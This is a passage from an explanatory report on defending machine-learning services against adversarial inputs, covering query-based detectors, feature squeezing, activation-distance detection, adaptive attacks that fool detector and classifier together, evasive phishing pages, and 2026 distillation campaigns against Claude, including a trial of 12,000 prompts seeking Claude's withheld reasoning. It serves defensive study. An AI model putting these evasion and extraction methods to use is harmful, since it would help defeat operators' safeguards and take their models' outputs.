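Doubling the spread from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the ceiling from nearly 100% to 29%, and accepting ten times as many false alarms raises it by only seven percentage points. Widening the cells would help more, but more natural images would then share a cell. The drop is steeper with more coordinates. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and a spread of 0.2, the ceiling is about 1%, no higher than the false-alarm rate. Requiring an exact match of the whole image is therefore too strict in practice, and Blacklight requires only about half the fingerprint to match.

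Hooda and colleagues also proved a general version of this ceiling for detectors that measure a distance between images and apply a threshold. The ceiling falls as the attack queries spread out. It rises if natural images lie further apart or if the detector's measure stretches some differences between images much more than others. It also rises with the false-alarm rate f, but only slightly at rates an operator would tolerate, because it contains the factor 1/(1 − f), which grows from 1.001 to 1.01 as f rises from 0.1% to 1%.

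Experiments give stronger evidence for the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for Blacklight and PIHA, using collections of a million images, and higher detection always came with more false alarms. Spreading the attacker's trial images further apart made the trade-off worse for both systems. It also made each step of the attack less effective, because more distant images gave a poorer estimate of the direction to move in.

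### Why surveillance video looks like an attack

A fixed camera above a car park records almost the same picture all day. A car may arrive or a person may walk past, but most of the image is tarmac and wall, and the windows that cover those parts keep the same hashes from one frame to the next. In an attack, every pixel changes a little, and rounding removes most of the changes. Both cases produce fingerprints that match in more than half their hashes, so a similarity test, which measures only that match, cannot tell them apart.

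*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on 100 harmless sequences, each of 50 successive surveillance stills. Blacklight wrongly flagged all 100 with its settings for small images and 96 with its settings for large ones. Retuning it for the highest overall accuracy eliminated these false alarms but cut the share of attack sequences it caught from 100% to 53% with small images and 41% with large ones.

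Similar problems could arise wherever customers photograph one thing repeatedly, for instance on a production line. An operator can't solve them by exempting everyone who sends similar images, because attackers also send them.

### Looking at how the queries change

In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, attackers who knew of the early detectors regained much of their success, with success rates reaching 78% on average against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. Researchers have since looked for evidence beyond the similarity of two images. Such evidence might deal with both these attackers and the surveillance cameras.

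Li, Zhang and colleagues link each query to the most similar earlier one and examine the shape of the resulting network. An attacker sends a batch of trial queries based on a starting image, moves to a new image, and bases the next batch on that one, so the links form an orderly tree. Similar harmless images form scattered clusters. The detector waits until a group has more than 15 queries, and it raised its first alarm after about 20, compared with five for Blacklight. But 98% of the queries it flagged were hostile, and attackers who knew about it succeeded only 4% of the time.

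*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) compares the changes between successive queries. Subtracting each of three consecutive queries from the next gives two changes, and *Delta Similarity* is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

An attack stands out because the cosine between successive changes in its queries is predictable, whatever the image shows. While estimating a direction, the attacker sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where x is the current image and the u's are random vectors. Subtracting each query from the next removes x and leaves the changes u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. With thousands of coordinates, random vectors are almost exactly at right angles to each other and almost equal in length. If that length is L, the dot product of the two changes is about −L² and each change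 has length of about √2 × L, so the cosine is about −L²/(2L²), or −0.5. Park and colleagues found a peak at −0.5 for HopSkipJump, which uses 96% of its queries for such estimates. For NES the peak was at −0.71, the value that results from adding each random vector to the image and then subtracting it.

By the same algebra, unrelated photos would also average near −0.5, but their values vary widely, while an attack's values cluster at a few points. Delta Similarity therefore collects the last 256 values in a histogram, and a small neural network classifies the histogram by its shape. In tests on small images, it detected the boundary attack 99.98% of the time, compared with 24% for Blacklight and 38% for PIHA. Attackers who had regained most of their success against Blacklight and PIHA succeeded at most 5% of the time against Delta Similarity. Park and colleagues found another evasion that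 reduced detection almost to zero, and added a preliminary filter that restored it to above 99%.

Filling the histogram takes 258 queries. An attack that needs 12,000 queries would still be at an early stage by then, but the one that Eykholt and colleagues found to take 63 queries on average could already be over. The order of the queries also matters, so an operator with many customers would first have to separate the traffic by customer, which brings back the problem of attackers with several accounts.

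Lee and colleagues also use the model's scores, which the operator has even if customers see only a label. Their detector first groups similar queries, much as Blacklight does but with a looser standard. Once a group has 15 queries, the detector takes the label the model gave the first query and tracks that label's score through the rest. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the scores should drift as the attack progresses, while the scores of surveillance stills should vary without a pattern. The detector raises an alarm if the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical check, finds that earlier scores help predict later ones.

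On ImageNet, this method caught practically all attack queries (a detection rate of 1.00, averaged over five attacks) and flagged 6% of harmless ones. Blacklight caught 91% of attack queries and flagged 42% of harmless ones. On small images, the false-alarm rate was 0% for this method and 31% for Blacklight. The first alarm came within 20 queries for small images and 45 for ImageNet. Lee and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade similarity tests. None succeeded within 50,000 queries, though the researchers tested only 20 images from each dataset.

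### What the false-alarm rates would mean in service

All the rates in this table are per query.

| Harmless images | Measured by | Blacklight | PIHA | Newer detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames of faces | Li, Shan and colleagues | 1.74% | Not tested | None |
| Video frames of faces, same collection | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% (network of links) |
| Street scenes for self-driving cars | Park and colleagues | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0.00% (Delta Similarity) |
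| Infrared images taken from the air | Park and colleagues | 16.92% | Cannot run | 1.29% (Delta Similarity) |
| Successive film frames | Park and colleagues | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% (Delta Similarity) |
| ImageNet photos and surveillance stills | Lee and colleagues | 42% | Not tested | 6% (scores over time) |

The false-alarm rates in the first two rows differ by a factor of 18, although both tests used the same detector and collection of videos. Li, Shan and colleagues removed identical frames before testing, but these were only 6% of the total, so most of the difference must come from how each team selected its frames or set up the detector. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to moments when the camera stays still for a second. The mixture of images also affects the rate. In the test by Lee and colleagues, two in seven harmless images were surveillance stills, so a detector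 that flagged every still and nothing else would have a false-alarm rate of 29%. Blacklight's 42% false-alarm rate would be far too pessimistic for a service that receives only holiday photos, and the 6% false-alarm rate may be as well.

Even so, a false-alarm rate of 6% per query is high. A service with the same mixture of images and 10 million harmless queries a day would get 600,000 false alarms daily. At that rate, a camera that sends one still a minute would set off 86 a day. The customer might tolerate the gaps if the operator only rejected the flagged stills, but if the operator closed the account at the first alarm, the camera would lose service after 17 minutes on average.

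A rate of 6% per sequence would produce far fewer false alarms. The same camera sends about 29 sequences of 50 stills a day, so it would trigger an average of 1.7 false alarms a day, with an 83% chance of at least one. Lee and colleagues did not measure a 6% rate per sequence. When they tested whole sequences, the detector flagged none of 300 harmless ones, including the 100 from surveillance cameras.

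The true false-alarm rate per sequence is probably not zero, however. Lee and colleagues set the statistical test's threshold to 0.025, so it should wrongly flag about 2.5% of sequences whose scores have no pattern over time. At that rate, 100 sequences would still have an 8% chance of producing no false alarms, and the camera would cause about five false alarms a week. The detector also repeats the test as a group of similar images grows, so a camera that runs all day has many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

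Real footage could also make the model's scores drift much as they do in an attack, for example as dusk falls over a car park or a lorry slowly approaches. Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills in the test that gave the 6%, which would have removed any such drift. The 100 surveillance sequences kept their order but covered only 50 stills each. An operator whose customers send camera footage would need to run the detector on days of that footage, in its original order, before letting it block anything.

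## A single altered input with no visible preparation

A stateful detector needs a run of similar queries to compare, and a transfer attack doesn't provide one. The target's query log contains only the finished image, uploaded from an account that may have behaved normally for years. Any evidence is in the image, the activations it causes and the model's answer. These are all effect signals, and an operator who wants to block the attack has to act on them before releasing the answer.

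### How an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who has a model on their own machine can calculate its *gradient*, which an outsider has to estimate. The gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and how strongly. A standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping each value within a set limit of the original. Eykholt and colleagues used steps of 2 and a limit of 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Their attack fooled an ordinary classifier of small photos after about seven queries on average, all of which an attacker could run offline.

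An input altered to fool one model often fools others too, because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied systems that recognise fake login pages by their logos, and found that logos altered to fool one system also worked against others. The altered input won't always fool another model, but a failed attempt looks like any other upload that the model classified correctly.

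Attackers can train a substitute model, download a public one or find a leaked one. Eykholt and colleagues describe how security researchers found source code and login credentials that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had exposed on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about the company's models. In another case, researchers at the security company Kaspersky tested their own malware detector by submitting data on a collection of files to it and training a substitute on the verdicts. These queries concerned many different files, so a search for near-identical queries would probably have missed them.

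The attacker doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could instead try random changes to a file and keep the one that works best. This takes more attempts, but they are easy to run on the attacker's own machine.

### Simplifying the image and asking again

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) observes that inputs often carry more detail than a model needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Its detector runs the classifier on the image as received and again on a simplified copy. An ordinary photo should get nearly the same answer both times. If an altered photo gets its wrong label from fine detail, simplifying it should remove some of that detail and change the answer.

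Reducing the number of colours is one way to simplify an image. Storing each value in three bits instead of eight leaves eight levels, each covering 32 of the original values. If an attacker raises a value from 101 to 107, the change disappears because both numbers lie between 96 and 127. But a change from 94 to 99 crosses a boundary and becomes larger.

Another way is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If an attacker has raised one pixel to 140 and its eight neighbours lie between 98 and 103, smoothing brings it back into that range.

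The detector then adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| Image | Dog / cat / other, as received | Dog / cat / other, simplified | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a dog | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Photo altered to pass as a cat | 0.10 / 0.88 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.22 / 0.03 | 1.32 |
| Photo altered more strongly | 0.01 / 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.93 / 0.02 | 0.10 |

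An operator would calibrate the threshold on past harmless images. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches the first altered photo. It misses the second because the model's confidence in the wrong label is so high that simplifying the photo barely changes the output.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported high detection accuracies against the best attacks known at the time, with 98.8% on handwritten digits and 87.5% on small photos. But accuracy is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If half the test images were harmless, a detector could wrongly flag a quarter of them and still reach 87.5% accuracy by catching every attack.

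*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that feature squeezing succeeded against five kinds of attack when the attackers didn't know about the detector. It adds that different attacks call for different simplifications of the input, so a detector should combine several. Each simplification requires another run of the classifier. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector, with little visible change to the images.

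### Measuring how unusual the activations are

An altered photo of a dog may look normal but produce activations that neither dogs nor cats usually produce. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a way to measure this. The operator first runs many normal images through the classifier and records the average activations for each class and how they vary. The detector then measures how far a new image's activations are from the nearest class average.

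Ordinary distance would be misleading, because some activations vary much more than others and many rise and fall together. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for both. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which uses it to detect jailbreaks, gives the formula:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x, and μ is their average over normal inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image that puts each activation 1 above its average has a distance of about 1.0. An image that puts the first 1 above its average and the second 1 below has a distance of about 4.5, because the two seldom move in opposite directions, even though neither value would be suspicious by itself.

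At each layer of the network, the full method finds the nearest class, shifts the image very slightly to bring it closer to that class, and measures the distance again. The shift is meant to widen the gap between normal and abnormal images. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combines the distances from all layers into one score.

The method assumes that the activations for each class form a bell-shaped cloud around their average. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports some support for this. Assigning images to the class with the nearest average worked about as well as the network's usual final step, or better. But this evidence is about normal images, so it doesn't show that an attacker can't find an altered image whose activations fall inside the wrong class's cloud.

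### Training a second classifier, and attacking it

Developers can also generate altered images and train a second classifier to tell them from normal ones, without having to decide in advance what makes an altered image unusual. But the second classifier may learn features specific to the attacks in its training data and miss an attack that works differently. It is also a neural network, so an attacker with a copy can calculate its gradient.

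An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both it and the original model. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector and tests it against an attacker with full access to the detector and the classifier. The attacker maximises the classifier's error minus the detector's score, rather than the error alone, while keeping every pixel change within the limit. The attacker therefore prefers a change that raises the error by 2 and the detector's score by 0.5 to one that raises the error by 3 and the score by 4. The same approach works on any detector whose score the attacker can calculate or estimate.

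Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found ten published detectors unreliable against attackers who knew how they worked.

### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing an altered image and classifying it correctly are closely linked tasks. Researchers had often assumed that noticing the alteration was easier.

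Let e be the largest change an attacker may make, under some measure of distance between images. A detector is robust for a photo if it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every version within e of it. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to e/2:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
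2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within e/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the original is a photo of a dog and the attacker has changed it by at most e/2. The search will find an image the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which lies within e/2 of the altered image. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within e/2 of the altered one, so it is within e of the original. A robust detector accepts images within that range only if it labels them correctly, so the label must be "dog".

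The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three, but can correct only one. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to e/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust to e.

The proof gives a way to check claims about detectors. If a detector handles 90% of photos correctly when attackers may change each pixel value by up to 8, then some classifier can do the same for changes of up to 4. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifiers reached about 79% on the standard collection of small photos. The equivalent claim about a detector received less scrutiny than the announcement of a 90% classifier would have.

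Tramèr examined 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the false-alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector from 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which left at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of managed 10% at half the change. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, including an example of each approach described above:

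| Detector | Images | Largest change (e) | Accuracy implied at e/2 | Best classifier at e/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Everyday photos (ImageNet) | 1.0 in total* | At least 67% | 54% |
| Activation distance | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 20 out of 255 per value | At least 81% | 59% |
| Trained detector | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Half the brightness range per pixel | At least 98% | 94% |

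*Square root of the summed squares of all changes.

Either these detectors were an unrecognized breakthrough in classification, or their tests were too weak. Tramèr considered weak tests more likely, because most of the papers had tried only fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. One detector for handwritten digits had supposedly withstood changes so large that an attacker could replace a 3 with a genuine 8, since they exceeded the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit.

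Results for detection and classification matched much more closely where researchers had mathematically proved their systems' robustness. A detector with such a guarantee reached 37% for changes of 8, and a classifier reached 39% for changes of 4.

### What the proof leaves open

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use. A small colour photo has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are nine options per value and about 10^2,931 images to search. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no equally strong fast classifier did. Tramèr doubted that this would help much, though he acknowledged that nobody knows for certain. A shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and his construction needs no more data than the detector.

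The proof requires a measure of distance under which two changes of e/2 can't add up to more than e. Researchers usually measure stickers and other patches by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, and that measure doesn't have this property. The proof also requires the detector's output to depend only on the image, so it doesn't cover stateful detectors.

More importantly for operators, the proof concerns the worst change an attacker could find. A detector that fails this standard may still catch most actual attacks if few attackers know about it or try to evade it. It would be a mistake to discard a detector that needs little compute just because a fully informed attacker can beat it, but its results against uninformed attackers don't predict how well it will work once attackers adapt.

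### Recent tests at fixed false-alarm rates

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUC, a score that covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless images. An operator needs to know the detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, uses a 5% false-alarm rate to compare with earlier work and treats 1% as closer to what deployment requires.

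*Learning to Verify* (2026) reports one of the more demanding recent tests of a trained detector for images. The attacks took the detector into account, and each test used 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier into giving a label the attacker chose. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the detector caught a substantial share of the attacks. Its results were similar for three attacks that limit the change to each pixel, including PGD, which was used to train the detector. Results varied more between image collections for an attack that limits the total change, which fits the concern that trained detectors do best on attacks like those they learned from.

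If one image in 100,000 is an attack, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 5,000 false alarms for each real attack, even if it catches every one. The operator can't wait for an account to collect several flags, because a transfer attack may consist of one image. Responding to a flag with a simple second check, such as asking for a new photo, is more realistic than blocking.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies activation-based detection to models that handle both images and text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The tests include unfamiliar image collections and attacks that were not used to select the features, both of which an operator would face. The detection threshold allows 2% false alarms on harmless development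 images.

Half the test images are altered, however, so the precision measured in these tests would be much lower in ordinary traffic.

The test in *USAD* has a different limitation because its statistic compares a group of images with normal ones, and the attacker altered every image in the group. One altered photo among thousands of ordinary uploads would shift the statistic much less.

### Phishing pages that got past a commercial detector

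All these tests assume an attacker who calculates small changes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simpler tactics. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector.

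*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this type, which compares a web page's appearance with the genuine pages of well-known brands. A page that matches a genuine site passes. The system marks any other page with a high similarity score as phishing, because it is probably an imitation. A page with a low score resembles no known brand, so it passes. Pages with scores in between go to a queue for human review, because the company wants to avoid false alarms.

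Apruzzese and colleagues report that in July 2022 alone, the detector in the first study gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. "Evaded" is slightly misleading because the detector did produce an effect signal, though one too weak to justify automatic blocking. Reviewing these pages at 12 an hour would take 750 hours a month, not counting any harmless pages in the queue.

Most of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined 100 of them and tried to infer how each had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts for each tactic, which add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several. The suggestions in the right-hand column are untested.

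| What the page looked like | Pages | What could still have given it away |
|---|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 | The name read as text, on an unrelated web address |
| Blurry logo | 23 | The company name elsewhere on the page |
| Cropped content | 20 | The remaining text and the login form |
| No company name | 16 | The logo, on an unrelated web address |
| No logo | 13 | The company name as text |
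| A different logo | 12 | The company name as text |
| Stretched logo | 11 | The logo after rescaling |
| Several forms or images | 10 | The form fields in the page's code |
| Patterned background | 8 | The page after removing visual noise |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 | A password field in the page's code |
| Masked elements | 3 | The page's code, if it still contains them |

Ji and colleagues recommend several of these checks, including text recognition, rescaling and noise removal. One real page in their collection replaced Facebook's lower-case logo with "FACEBOOK" in another font. Software that reads text would still recognise the word, and the web address would show that the page wasn't Facebook's. Such a check needs further conditions to limit false alarms, since many legitimate shops display the PayPal name.

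Checks for tiny pixel changes would probably have added little, because a person could see most of these alterations. Activation distance might have flagged the many pages that were unlike the training data, but it would also flag harmless sites with unfamiliar designs. Ji and colleagues showed that a visual detector can do badly on such sites. They tested seven systems on up to 451,514 real phishing pages and 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites. One system, PhishZoo, did worse than guessing, flagging 78% of the phishing pages and 93% of the legitimate ones.

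The study of the 100 pages can't show how common calculated attacks are. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or a poor copy, and as Yuan and colleagues point out, only the attacker could confirm which. The sample also came from pages on which the detector was uncertain, so a page altered well enough to get a low score would have passed as harmless and been left out. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that attackers had used gradients, but they say they can't prove whether any did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding in its discussion of network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query and whose gradients they can't see.

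An operator can also avoid relying on one model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having several layers. The first layers stop attacks on a large scale, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The detector's response is delayed, so a spammer may not know which action triggered it. A single altered image that fools the last layer must also get past the earlier ones.

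When every automatic check fails, the intended victim may notice the attack. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people 18 phishing pages that a commercial detector was uncertain about, without mentioning phishing. Participants rated how far they agreed that each page belonged to a popular brand, with 5 meaning full agreement. The average was about 4, and about 4.5 for the five most convincing pages. Yuan and colleagues told their 470 participants to look for phishing, and these participants recognised real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. Changes that confuse a detector can therefore also make a page less convincing. A user's report comes too late for anyone who has already typed in a password, but it can warn the operator before the next person opens the page.

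## The distillation campaigns against Claude and other language models

Copying a language model takes thousands or even millions of answers, whereas a transfer attack can succeed with one upload. The copier has to open accounts, pay for them and keep sending queries for days or months, which leaves traces in several data streams. In 2026, AI companies and the US government published reports of such campaigns. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because the logs are private, and the companies compete with those they accuse.

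### What companies and governments reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying from its language model, Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and resell access.

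Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. In April testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Google's report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, and a letter from OpenAI to a House committee. Google gave the example of an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. On 23 April, the White House accused entities in China of running distillation campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation slander.

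On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to the three companies Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six had taken billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September.

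Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed the largest to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges from May to July, more than nine times the total Anthropic had reported in February. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

### Accounts, payments and a trial run

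Account and payment data give the earliest signs. Anthropic says that Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Some honest customers use these too. Suppose that 1% of honest customers use a disposable address, 5% a virtual card and 2% a residential proxy. If these habits were independent, only one honest customer in 100,000 would use all three. But people who care about privacy tend to combine them. If half of those with a disposable address also used the other two, one in 200 would use all three, and flagging that combination would raise 2,500 false alarms among 500,000 honest customers.

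Links between accounts are stronger evidence than the features of any one account. The DeepSeek accounts that Anthropic described in February shared payment methods. In a separate case involving virus research, Anthropic found an account with a randomly generated email address, whose operators logged in through the same proxies used by a group of accounts it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

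Someone who copies a model using stolen API keys avoids some of these links, and only the account's usage changes. The agencies therefore suggest watching for sudden changes in identifying metadata, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Proxy services also make it hard to tell who is behind a query. Anthropic reported in February that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic later banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Closing one network can therefore interrupt several campaigns, but it can also cut off people who bought access for ordinary work.

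Before a larger campaign, one company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to obtain the full record of Claude's reasoning. Claude writes out this reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic withholds the full record because it is especially valuable for training a rival model. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of the requests failed and that the company then used the successful methods in the campaign.

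A trial like this could be a very clear sign of preparation. A detector that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests would block about 12 out of 12,000, but it would block thousands in the trial. If the company spread the trial over 5,000 accounts, though, each account would have only two or three blocked requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether it detected the trial before the larger campaign began.

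Some preparation may take place in public. Xiaomi launched its MiMo-V2-Pro model with a free trial, which it later extended. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi did this to collect developers' sessions, which it then ran through Claude to produce training data. Most of the traffic to Claude began as the free period was ending. The offer would have been useless as a warning at the time, because AI companies often give away access to new models.

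### What the queries had in common

Once extraction is under way, the query log becomes the main evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might write such a prompt, but in a distillation campaign, variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. MiniMax, for instance, concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's accounts also synchronised their queries, which suggested that a central system was distributing them.

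The agencies' list of warning signs includes accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately. Legitimate customers can show the same signs. A shop's customer service bot may send the same template day and night, and a developer who has just subscribed may have a large job waiting. An operator that had only the text of the queries would have even more trouble telling such customers from a campaign, because it couldn't check who was paying or where the traffic came from.

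Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showing them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Looking for repeated templates would not have exposed these requests, because real people had written them for their own purposes. One customer, an engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company, unknowingly sent Anthropic the login details of several Chinese firms.

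According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from vendors that had recorded them. It could therefore get training data without querying Claude, and those exchanges appear in the query log under the original users. But SenseTime left a different trace when it used Claude to write its distillation software.

### Why a volume limit catches Alibaba and misses Moonshot

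The simplest way to look for extraction is to count each account's queries. Anthropic's September figures give very different rates for different campaigns:

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Z.ai, one part of its campaign | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
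| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 5.6 |

For Alibaba, the calculation is 3,000,000 / 3,500, or about 857, which is slightly too high because both figures are rounded. For Moonshot, it is 300,000 / (5,380 × 10), or 5.6. The Z.ai figure assumes that the 273 accounts carried all the exchanges in that row and no others. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Z.ai in the same ten days, and if they all went through these accounts, the rate was about 1,100.

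A limit of 500 queries per account per day would flag the average Alibaba account but not the average Moonshot account, which sends about 1/90 of that number. Lowering the limit to five would flag Moonshot's accounts, but also anyone who has a short conversation with a chatbot. Even the higher limit would cause false alarms, because a programmer who uses Claude as a coding agent can easily send hundreds of requests in a day, since the agent makes a new one after each step.

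The Moonshot rate comes from one ten-day sample. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July, or about 250,000 a day, compared with 30,000 a day in the sample. If the same 5,380 accounts had sent all of these exchanges, each would have averaged about 46 a day, still far below the limit.

A volume limit makes large campaigns more expensive. To send 3 million queries a day while staying under 500 per account, Alibaba would have needed over 6,000 accounts. At Moonshot's rate, it would have needed about 540,000 accounts, each with an email address and a payment method. Buying that many accounts would also create more account and payment data for the operator to search.

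An operator can instead count requests by group of accounts. Moonshot's 30,000 requests a day would stand out if the operator knew they came from one customer. Anthropic writes that it tries to attribute a proxy network to an organisation instead of banning its accounts one at a time. Most of the 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, but many honest customers are there too, so location can support an attribution but not prove it.

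### How much warning Anthropic had of MiniMax's model

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. The detection came before the harm if the harm is the release of a rival product, but too late for the exchanges MiniMax had already collected if the harm is the loss of Claude's answers. Anthropic gives neither the date of detection nor the number of exchanges before it, so the lead time in days is unknown.

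The distilled model may also have become useful well before its release. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. An operator that delays its response to gain more certainty, because the rival product is still months from release, may therefore act too late.

Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A weekly review of the logs, like the lender's in the forged-licence example, could have missed the first six days of extraction from the new model. Hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts switching together could also be a sign of an attack. But many honest customers try a new model on the day it comes out, so the operator would need to know how quickly ordinary accounts switched before treating MiniMax's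 speed as suspicious.

Evidence outside the logs helped Anthropic identify who was responsible. Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with the company's public product roadmap, and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Other AI companies had sometimes seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

The last of these effects, a rival's product release, is hard to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 after a campaign aimed at the cybersecurity skills of leading American models. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable at cyber tasks of the models whose weights anyone can download. By the time of the release, it was too late for Anthropic to withhold any answers used in training. The release also doesn't show how much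 those answers contributed, since Z.ai's own research could account for some of the model's ability.

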